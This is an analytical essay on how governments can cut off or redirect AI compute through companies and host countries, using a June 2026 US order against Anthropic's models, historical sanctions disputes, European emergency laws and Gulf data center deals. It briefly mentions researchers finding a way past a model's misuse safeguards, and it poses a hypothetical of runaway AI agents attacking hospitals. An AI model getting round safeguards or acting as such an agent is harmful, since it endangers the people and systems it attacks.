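The June 2026 order to Anthropic is the best evidence of how far and how fast a government can act through a company. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

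On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with compute, told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Accounts of Friday differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and said that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

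The government wrote only to Anthropic, which passed the instruction on to Amazon, the company running the machines. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. At 9:26 p.m. Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its service for running various developers' models, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of the notice, records the time. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

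The letter's licence requirement covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter did not order a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest which country a user is in, but it can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American one.

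Many requests also came from software. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, other companies had built AI models into their internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign contractor could be using one without logging in to Anthropic. A rule based on location would have been easier to follow.

#### A doubtful legal basis

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds its legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. It also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone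 who asks Fable a question never sees the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has released any technology to them.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the order at least plausible. The model's weights fit the export rules well, and some of its answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for, say, a cyberweapon. A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify on those grounds. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

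Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce on 18 June whether it had followed the consultation and notice procedures for controlling emerging technology. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that, unlike a licence decision, a letter of this kind does not need sign-off from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

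The models had been offline for days before anyone formally raised these objections. Anthropic had disagreed with the order from the start but obeyed it at once. In a crisis, a cut-off order can therefore work without being clearly lawful, as long as it is plausible enough that the company won't risk defying it.

#### How it ended

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of American organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* quotes wording that also covered those organisations' foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day.

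By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic's own list of commitments also included "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

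That last commitment is the only promise of compute the government received in the episode. Anthropic presented its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it isn't clear how much the order had to do with this one. It would still be natural for a company in that position to offer capacity. Other developers noticed the government's power too. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, after what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes as a government request.

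### Why stopping work is easier than redirecting it

These cases suggest that a cut-off order needs only the company's obedience, while a redirection order also needs power, staff, connections and the host country's tolerance.

Suppose Washington orders the American operator in Dublin to stop serving the French developer. The operator cancels some credentials and 60,000 chips go idle. They stay idle for as long as the operator obeys, and Ireland can't restore the service just by objecting. Suppose instead that Washington wants to use those chips to repair hospital software. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the work needs 90 megawatts of Irish electricity around the clock. Technicians in Ireland have to replace failed parts, and the results have to leave over Irish cables. Irish authorities could interrupt any of this at any time.

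In a made-up example, the company's obedience, the power, the staff, the connections and the host's tolerance each have a 90% chance of lasting a month, independently of one another. The cut-off would last the month 90% of the time because it needs only the company's obedience, while redirection would last only 59% of the time because it needs all five. In reality the conditions are linked, because a hostile host can take away the power, staff and connections together. Redirection could be almost as reliable as a cut-off if the host is friendly, but it might fail within a week if the host is determined to stop it.

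US law also makes it easier for the government to forbid activity abroad than to compel it. Sanctions and export controls are well-tested ways to forbid it, but the government's main law for ordering production does not apply outside the United States. After the June order, the machines that had been running Fable stayed with Anthropic and its cloud providers, who could use them for other models.

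Redirection can be just as quick, though, when the operator is using the chips itself. Working from Seattle, the operator could switch the 30,000 chips it keeps in Dublin for its own services to defensive work without displacing any customers, and perhaps without anyone in Ireland noticing. The site would already have its power, staff and connections. The difficulty would come later, if Ireland found out and objected.

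Cut-off orders work only on what the company still controls. Washington could not have withdrawn Fable so easily if foreign customers had held their own copies of the weights, and it can't use Microsoft's control plane to switch off machines that Bleu runs. Customers and courts in the host country can also resist a cut-off. Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, sued Microsoft in Delhi in July 2025 after the company suspended its services over EU sanctions, and Microsoft restored them within days. Courts elsewhere have overridden such orders.

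A cut-off also affects people who use the model for legitimate work. A British member of Parliament said that UK hospitals had been using Fable when it was withdrawn. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. If the agents attacking American hospitals were running on an American company's model, the government could probably stop them within hours by ordering the model withdrawn. But the order might also take the model away from the people repairing the hospitals' software, and the government would still have to find chips for the repair work.

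### American-owned ships under foreign flags

Military planners have faced a similar problem with ships. During the twentieth century, American shipowners registered many of their vessels in countries such as Panama, Liberia and Honduras, where crews cost less and taxes were lower. A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, but planners counted many of these vessels as under "effective US control" and expected to be able to use them in a war. A 1984 Defense Department study concluded that the United States would depend heavily on American-owned tankers under foreign flags to supply its forces with fuel.

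This count had a firmer legal basis than any similar count of compute would have today. *46 USC Appendix 1242*, an older version of the law, let the government requisition any vessel owned by American citizens during a declared national emergency, and the current code keeps that power. The government also checks who owns the ships, since a foreign-flagged ship counts only if Americans own it. According to the Maritime Administration's *Effective U.S. Control (EUSC)/Parent Company*, a 2026 request to continue its annual survey, officials start from commercial shipping registers and then contact about 60 owners directly.

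Legal ownership did not guarantee that the ships would be available. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Liberia, one of the main countries the planners relied on, forbade ships under its flag to carry arms to the conflict. The crews were largely foreign, and an American requisition could not make a Filipino or Greek sailor enter a war zone. The fleet also consisted mostly of tankers and bulk carriers, which are useful for fuel but can't easily carry tanks and trucks.

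The fleet never faced a full test. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the military hired foreign ships on the open market instead of requisitioning American-owned ones. The count was therefore a reasonable estimate of how many ships the government could legally demand from owners, but a poor estimate of how many would arrive. The annual survey still has this weakness because it records each ship's flag, size, speed, insurers and owner, but not the nationality of its crew or whether the flag state would let it sail.

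The United States lacks even this much for compute. Congress has passed no law that lets the President requisition American-owned data centers abroad, and no agency publishes a yearly count of the chips in them. Location is also a bigger obstacle for data centers than for ships. A willing shipowner can order a vessel to an American port, where the flag state can do little to interfere, but a willing cloud company still has to do the work in the host country for as long as the emergency lasts.

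## What a host country can refuse, override or take

Even a company willing to switch its foreign machines to American work needs the host country to allow it. Ireland, for example, might be glad to help against a cyberattack, since ransomware shut down much of its health service's computer network in May 2021. But it would expect a say in how machines on its soil were used, and if the attack spread, it might want them for its own hospitals. The Irish government could try to forbid the company from obeying American orders, compel the local subsidiary to do something else, or take over the machines.

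### Laws against obeying foreign orders

Europe's most familiar defence against foreign orders, Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects personal data. A foreign court or agency's demand that a company transfer or disclose such data has force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance (*CHAPTER V Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*). The company may have another lawful ground for handing over the data, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) recommends referring the foreign authority to the national one. Breaches can bring fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The GDPR also applies in Norway, through the European Economic Area agreement. Britain dropped Article 48 from its own version at the end of 2020 (Better Regulation, *Article 48 Transfers or disclosures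 not authorised by Union law*).

Article 48 of the GDPR would not stop an American operator from running new work on its chips in Dublin, because neither the defenders' model entering Ireland nor the results leaving it would need to contain Europeans' personal data. The GDPR matters more when the operator clears existing customers' work off the machines. A cloud company that handles personal data for a customer may do so only on the customer's instructions, and it must protect the data against loss. If it wiped a clinic's job and lost patient records, it would probably be in breach. If it saved the job to storage first, the clinic's main complaint would be about the contract. The EU's Data Act adds some protection against foreign governments' access to non-personal data, but it doesn't give the host country control of the machines either.

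The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids companies registered in the EU to comply, by any act or deliberate omission, with the American laws listed in its annex unless the European Commission gives permission. When President Trump reinstated the Iran sanctions in 2018, the EU extended the statute to cover them, according to Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021).

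Courts have not been very sympathetic to companies caught between the two systems. Pipe Survey International, a Dutch company, agreed in 2017 to inspect pipelines in Iran but suspended the work when the sanctions returned. It pleaded *force majeure*, meaning that an event beyond its control excused it from performing. In April 2020 the Rotterdam court ruled that the sanctions alone were not enough, according to Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds “force majeure” argument inadmissible*. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* describes the plea as hard to establish in the Netherlands, although an Amsterdam court accepted it once.

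*Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) came closer to computing, because the German company had ended an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. If the evidence suggests that a company was complying with American sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason for ending the contract. But the court also told national courts to consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company too much.

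The statute could therefore forbid an Irish subsidiary from reassigning its chips or cutting off a customer, but only if the American order rested on a listed law. The list covers sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but not the Defense Production Act or American export controls. The EU can add laws to the list, but the 2018 additions took effect two months after the Commission adopted them. The statute also does not bind the American parent company, whose engineers in Seattle could issue the commands themselves.

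Britain could act faster under its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. Parliament passed the Act after American antitrust cases against an alleged uranium cartel, and *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1983), a case note, describes the powers it created in response. For example, a minister can stop people in Britain from complying with American demands for evidence. The Act also lets a minister forbid anyone doing business in Britain to comply with foreign measures that control international trade and threaten British trading interests. Because the Act defines trade to include any business activity, this power could cover running a data center. The company's lawyers could still argue that an American order to reassign some chips isn't a measure controlling international trade.

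### Fruehauf's trailers for China

A ban on obeying foreign orders is of limited use if foreign owners control the company's board. France dealt with that problem in 1965. Berliet, a French truck maker, had ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France and planned to export them to China, which was under an American embargo. Americans affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of Fruehauf-France's shares. When US officials began to investigate, the group's international arm told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract.

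Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to sue. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, and cancelling would have exposed the company to more than five million francs in damages. If the company had collapsed, more than 600 French employees would have lost their jobs.

The French directors, who were a minority on the board, went to the commercial court. It put a temporary administrator in charge of the company for three months, with instructions to complete the contract, and the Paris appeal court upheld the decision. The judges relied on French company law, which required the directors to act in the interests of the company as a whole, even against the wishes of its majority shareholders. They therefore did not need to decide whether the American embargo was valid. The US government dropped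 the matter because the Americans no longer controlled the company.

US rules at the time claimed authority over any foreign company that Americans owned or controlled. But Corcoran noted in *The Trading with the Enemy Act* that the government had apparently never used this authority on the companies directly, preferring to pressure their American shareholders. This could work well if the host country did not intervene. In one well-known Canadian case, it prevented a sale of 1,000 motor vehicles to China.

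### The Soviet gas pipeline

A much larger dispute began in December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and banned American exports of equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made the equipment under American licences, even if they had already signed their contracts. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that French, British, Italian and German companies defied him.

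Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, came under pressure first because it had the earliest delivery dates. It was making 21 compressors for the pipeline with its parent's technology. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the company's services and ordered it to finish and deliver the compressors. The first ones were loaded onto a Soviet ship three days later under tight police supervision, according to Perlow's *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (1983). Even in France, opposition politicians said the order might be illegal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982).

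Two hours after the ship sailed, US officials asked for an order barring Dresser France from any trade in American goods and technology (Appleton, 1984, *Dresser Industries*). They got it the same day and narrowed it to oil and gas equipment 12 days later. They issued similar orders against companies in Italy, Britain and West Germany. The US Commerce Secretary estimated that the orders would cost four European companies between $75 million and $600 million each in sales over three years, and would cost American companies about $600 million.

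Britain used its 1980 Act to direct four companies not to comply with the American ban. In the Netherlands, a private customer took the conflict to court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, Sensor then backed out, citing the embargo. On 17 September the district court in The Hague ordered it to deliver or pay a daily fine.

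The Dutch court treated Sensor as a Dutch company regardless of who owned it, and found that the sale had no direct effect inside the United States. According to Appleton, the court also held that the United States could rely on the *protective principle*, the rule about foreign threats to a state's security, only if its national security or creditworthiness was at stake. An attack on hospitals and power companies would meet that test, so the United States could use the principle against the attackers. It would be much harder to use against a French developer that was only leasing chips someone else needed.

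Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November and announced that the allies had reached a "substantial agreement" to restrict credit to the Soviet Union. Three hours later the French foreign ministry said France was not a party to it. American courts had refused to suspend the penalties against Dresser, but they never decided whether the US government had authority over the French company.

### What remote control would change

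In 1965 and 1982, France could get its way by controlling people and goods on its soil, because the parent companies in Detroit and Dallas could not switch off the machine tools remotely. An administrator could tell a factory to finish its trailers, and police could watch the compressors being loaded.

An American cloud company can often switch off its machines in Dublin remotely. If Washington ordered it to drop its French customer, an Irish court might appoint an administrator to keep the service going, as the French court did at Fruehauf. The administrator would control the building and could direct the Irish staff. But if engineers in Seattle had already cancelled the customer's credentials, and the Irish staff lacked permission to restore them, the administrator could do little. Cutting the site's link to Seattle might make matters worse if the machines relied on it to verify users.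 The company could also cut off the customer well before a court heard the case. The June 2026 cut-off took less than five hours, while Sensor's customer got its judgment three months after the American ban.

The host is in a stronger position against a redirection order, because it can defeat the order just by stopping the machines. But disconnecting the site would also cut off the French customer, so the Irish government would have good reason to try negotiating first.

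A company that sided with its host would still have to answer to the US government. In the Dresser case, US officials cited testimony that the American manager of the group's compressor business could have told the French subsidiary to obey or ignore the French order. They also accused the company of encouraging France to issue that order. An operator with direct control of its Irish machines would find it even harder to argue that Ireland had forced it to disobey the US government.

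The penalty could also hurt more today. Some of the European manufacturers could keep working in 1982 because General Electric had already delivered the rotors, a key part of their turbines. A defiant cloud company would soon need American replacements and software.

### Angary and the Dutch ships

If the host doesn't trust the company to keep a site running, it can take the site over. International law has long recognised a similar right, called *angary*, which lets a country at war take and use neutral property in its territory if it urgently needs the property and pays compensation.

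In March 1918 the United States was short of ships to carry troops and supplies to Europe, so President Wilson seized 87 Dutch merchant ships in American ports. The Netherlands, which was neutral, protested strongly. The United States sailed the ships with its own crews and promised to pay for their use and for any losses.

A host that seized a data center would also need its own staff, who would probably be harder to assemble than a ship's crew. Even skilled engineers need the right credentials to run someone else's cloud, whereas trained sailors can take charge of an unfamiliar ship. Without those credentials, the host might have to erase the machines and install its own software, which could take days or weeks and would destroy any work still on them. Chips with locked startup software might not run the new system at all.

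Angary would rarely help a host country much, since it applies only in war and only to neutrals' property. A foreign company that builds a data center there is already subject to the host's ordinary law, so the host can use its domestic emergency powers instead.

### European emergency laws

Some of the main European laws are broad enough to let a government requisition time on AI chips, though none was designed for that and most predate the AI boom.

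| Law | When it applies | Does it cover computing services? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | A threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security in the UK | Probably, though it doesn't name them |
| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | An internal market emergency that EU governments have declared | Doubtful, because its priority requests concern goods |
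| Norway's Business Preparedness Act 2011 | A supply crisis, in peace or war | Yes, as part of services in general |
| Sweden's Requisition Act 1978 | War, the danger of war, or extraordinary conditions caused by war | Partly, because the state can take the use of equipment |
| Finland's Emergency Powers Act 2011 | Emergency conditions, which since 2022 have included some hybrid threats | Partly, through powers to keep information systems working |
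| Ireland | No general requisition law of similar breadth | Would probably need new legislation |

The British Act is the most sweeping. Ministers can make emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation, if the need is urgent and existing laws are inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The emergency has to threaten somewhere in the United Kingdom, so ministers could not use the Act simply to help American hospitals, although they could if the same agents were about to attack British ones.

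The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since May 2026. In a declared emergency, it lets the Commission ask companies to put certain orders ahead of others. This resembles an American rated order, except that the company may decline. If it accepts, the request takes priority over its other contracts and protects it against claims from customers whose orders are delayed. The Act excludes semiconductors, which have separate crisis rules under the EU's Chips Act. Those rules can give an order priority at a chip factory, but they don't provide computing time on chips already running.

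The Norwegian law fits the hospital case best, because it covers services and doesn't require a war. It lets the government make companies prioritise or redistribute what they supply. At Narvik, an order to Nordscale could keep the building running, but Norway would also need Microsoft or Nscale to change what the chips were doing.

Sweden's law gives the state broad powers once it is in force, but a peacetime attack by criminals or runaway AI agents might not bring it into force. Finland has gone further in preparing for attacks short of war, but its emergency powers over information systems are mainly for keeping essential systems running. It is doubtful that they could be used to give a data center entirely new work.

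### Irish clouds and Nordic AI sites

Ireland is an EU member but stays out of military alliances. Its constitution lets parliament pass sweeping emergency laws in wartime, even during a war that Ireland has not joined, but an AI attack on hospitals might not qualify. If it didn't, the government would have to respect the constitution's ordinary protection of property. It would probably try to make a deal with the owners, as it did early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when it contracted with private hospitals to use their beds and staff.

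Irish governments also have strong economic reasons not to seize American data centers, because a small group of mostly American multinationals pays much of the country's corporation tax. Ireland's neutrality would make it more awkward for the government to help with an American military operation than to help repair hospital software, but it has not stopped Ireland from long allowing American troops to pass through Shannon Airport.

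The bigger difficulty in Ireland might be that much of the capacity there is general cloud, on machines that often have no AI chips. If an operator displaced customers from other European countries, their governments could complain to Dublin as well as to Washington.

The large Nordic AI sites are simpler to redirect. A single tenant may rent tens of thousands of suitable chips, as Microsoft plans to do at Narvik, so one company could free enough chips for the defenders by interrupting its own work. Norway, Sweden and Finland are members of NATO and have defense agreements that give American forces access to particular military sites. These ties would make it easier for the United States to ask to use a commercial data center, but they give it no right to do so.

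The Nordic governments have also done more to prepare to use private companies' resources in a crisis of their own. Norway has required data center operators to register with its communications regulator since 2025, which helps the government identify which companies to contact. In a crisis confined to the United States, Narvik might be a more accommodating place than Dublin. But in a war in northern Europe, Norway would have a reason to keep the chips for itself and much of the legal power to do so.

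### Sovereign clouds and the kill switch

A host can also prepare for a foreign order by changing how a site works. Many countries have reason to do so. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American companies operate 48% of data center projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. Services that promise customers more local control are usually called "sovereign cloud." In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that the designs of these services vary widely in how much control they actually transfer.

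In the lightest version, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but keeps data in the region and may let customers hold their own encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to go to court against any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take this promise as an implicit admission that such an order could reach them. The promise would help only if the company could keep the service running until a judge ruled, and Anthropic's response in June 2026 suggests that a company may obey before then.

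A stronger design puts a local company in charge of the machines. Bleu does this in France with Microsoft's software, and S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, does it with Google's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has narrower legal protection because Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries.

To keep running after a cut-off, a site has to do for itself whatever it relied on its parent company for. Local systems have to check users' identities, assign machines and supply the software those machines load. Microsoft has promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, with legal rights for European partners to use them if necessary.

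Such a site might run normally for weeks after losing contact. Problems would build up as security updates stopped arriving, licences expired and spare parts ran out. Having the source code would help, but local engineers would have to understand millions of lines of it well enough to fix faults. During a fast-moving cyberattack, even a short gap in security updates could be dangerous.

Some clouds, mostly for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, have no permanent connection to the American company. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated these systems are, and note that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to an American "kill switch". An isolated site also needs its own copy of any AI model it uses. This is much easier with open-weight models, which anyone can download, than with models whose developers keep the weights private.

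The best-known reason to doubt sovereign clouds is testimony from a Microsoft executive. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the legal and public affairs director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry on public procurement. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

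This testimony undermines any claim that keeping data in Europe puts it beyond the reach of laws like the CLOUD Act. It is weaker support for the broader charge, which critics often use it to make, that American sovereign clouds are a sham, because it concerned only whether Microsoft would hand over data. Whether Bleu could keep running if Washington ordered Microsoft to cut it off depends on who holds the credentials, how much software is stored locally and how long the site can run without updates. The French government could learn a good deal about this by having Bleu disconnect from Microsoft for a month as a test.

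The same designs would also make it harder for the United States to borrow the machines in a crisis. If a French ministry moves its work from Microsoft's own cloud to Bleu, France can more easily direct the chips that do the work, and the United States has a harder time reaching them through Microsoft.

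## The Gulf data centers: export licences, host agreements and war damage

In the Gulf, the host government and the local operator are often nearly the same party. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, as The Straits Times notes. Humain, which has similar plans, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. US officials might persuade an American operator in Dublin before the Irish government had taken a position, whereas a request to G42 in Abu Dhabi is in effect a request to the state. That could make redirection very quick if the state wanted to help, and nearly impossible if it didn't.

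### The agreements of 2025

President Trump announced AI deals with both countries on a tour of the Gulf in May 2025. The UAE agreement provides for a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts (GW) of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the two governments would also tighten checks on who may use the machines. The press reported a preliminary deal for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centers in the UAE.

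Two days before the presidents unveiled the campus, the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden administration rule that would have capped the UAE's chip imports. According to a minority staff report for the Senate Banking Committee, this let the UAE receive three or four times as many chips as before.

The Saudi side began mostly with company deals. Humain, founded that same week, arranged to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips as a first instalment. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI in November, when the Saudi crown prince visited Washington. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt (MW) data center with Humain during the visit, and that Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

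Hours later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain's limit was about 6% of the number it had just said it wanted.

### What is running

Far less capacity is running so far than is planned. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. Its first 200 MW were due in 2026, and a company press release from mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described them as due.

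In Saudi Arabia, some chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were serving Humain's customers by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain and Nvidia announced another 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, to be installed in stages from the last quarter of 2026.

| Project | Announced size | Progress by early December 2026 | Expected users |
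|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | First 200 MW due by the end of the year | US cloud companies and other approved providers |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | First machines running | Humain's customers |
| Humain with xAI | 500 MW | Announced | Probably xAI, Musk's AI company |
| Humain with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW | First stage due by the end of the year | An unnamed US customer for 50 MW |

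Humain's recent borrowing suggests that grid connections are coming before chips. In November it signed two loan agreements with a Saudi state fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that one pays for chips using about 25 MW, while the other pays for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. Estimating Saudi compute from its power connections could therefore overstate it by a factor of 40.

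American cloud companies also have capacity in the region. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the UAE and licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has data center regions in the UAE and Bahrain, and a Saudi one was ready to launch in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

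For the defenders in the hospital case, the American tenants matter most. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the unnamed US customer will have 50 MW. If Humain's 27,000 chips and 84 MW describe the same machines, each chip needs about 3 kilowatts, and that customer will have about 16,000 chips. It could lend several thousand without displacing anyone else, and US officials could put pressure on it at home. They would have much less influence over a tenant like Nebius, an Amsterdam cloud company that will be the first customer at another Humain site, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

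### What an export licence lets Washington do

Before the chips leave, Commerce can set licence terms on who will hold them, how the site will guard them and what the company must report. Afterwards, US officials can check that the chips are still where they should be. If the company breaks the terms, Commerce can penalise it and stop further deliveries.

G42 has done much to meet these demands. It removed Huawei equipment as part of a 2024 deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, and in February 2026 it built US-specified monitoring into its own data centers, according to The Next Web. The following month, US officials praised its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of controls on the use of American chips. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture",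 a military term for a shared, up-to-date view of a situation.

If that information included how busy each cluster was, US officials might know more about idle chips in Abu Dhabi than about those in Virginia. But they would still need G42 or a tenant to assign the chips to new work, because a licence restricts what the holder may do with the hardware but doesn't give the US government ownership of it.

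In July 2026 the United States eased its controls on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, receive the chips there without a licence. Everyone else in the UAE still needs one, including other state-owned companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the change recognised the UAE's support for American interests, including in the war against Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

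The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep the approval. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's account of a Bloomberg report. An American parent would bring G42 under more US rules, but a rated order would still have no legal force in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government would control the power supply and the land.

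The July rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs export licences. BIS does not currently enforce the same requirement for chips going to Ireland or Norway, unless the buyer is headquartered in China or certain other countries. The US government therefore has more control over chip deliveries to Saudi Arabia than to Ireland, even though Ireland's courts and American operators make the outcome of a request there easier to predict.

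Suppose G42 refused to lend chips during the hospital attack. Commerce could withdraw its approval, which would stop further shipments of chips. That would be a serious threat to a company that has installed a small part of what it plans, especially in the months before April 2027. But G42 and its tenants could keep using the machines already in Abu Dhabi however they wanted. Stopping shipments would also hurt the American companies that intend to rent there, so officials might hesitate to do it.

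#### No published right to priority use

None of the published terms gives the United States priority use of these chips in an emergency. The 2025 announcement of the campus specifies only who may rent the compute in normal times. The July rule covers deliveries and approved recipients, but not who may use installed chips in a crisis.

The November 2025 licences could contain an unpublished priority clause, since Commerce did not spell out their security and reporting conditions when it announced them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising those conditions. But the public description of them is about protecting the chips, and a planner who hasn't seen a priority clause should assume there isn't one.

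Commerce could ask for such a clause when G42 next needs approval. The clause might require the company to free a tenth of its chips within 48 hours, at the normal price, if both governments declared an emergency. Commerce could enforce this in Abu Dhabi only by withholding future chips. The main benefit would be that the Emirati government had agreed in advance, so officials would not have to negotiate whether to free the chips while hospitals were losing their systems.

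### Data embassies

Some governments also keep control of computers on foreign soil through data embassies. At these sites, the host state agrees that the other state's law applies, or at least that the host's own officials will stay out.

Estonia made the first well-known agreement of this kind with Luxembourg in 2017. Cyberattacks had disrupted Estonian government and banking websites ten years earlier, and officials worried about what would happen to the country's digital records if an enemy occupied it. Estonia now keeps copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, on its own machines in a Luxembourg state data center. The agreement protects the Estonian premises from search and requisition, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter them without permission. The two governments wrote a special treaty because it was unclear whether the ordinary rules on embassies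 would cover a room of servers.

Saudi Arabia proposed something much more ambitious in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment. The draft has three categories:

- A *private hub* is for a foreign government's own use, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and comes closest to Estonia's arrangement.
- An *extended hub* is a site that an approved operator runs for customers under the foreign state's law, again with an agreement between the governments.
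- A *virtual hub* is a service from a provider in Saudi Arabia whose customers' data falls under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi authorities have designated.

Saudi Arabia's consultation on the draft closed in May 2025. Shortly before the war with Iran, *If Compute is the New Oil*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, still described Saudi and Emirati "digital embassies" as proposals. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have adopted the draft since.

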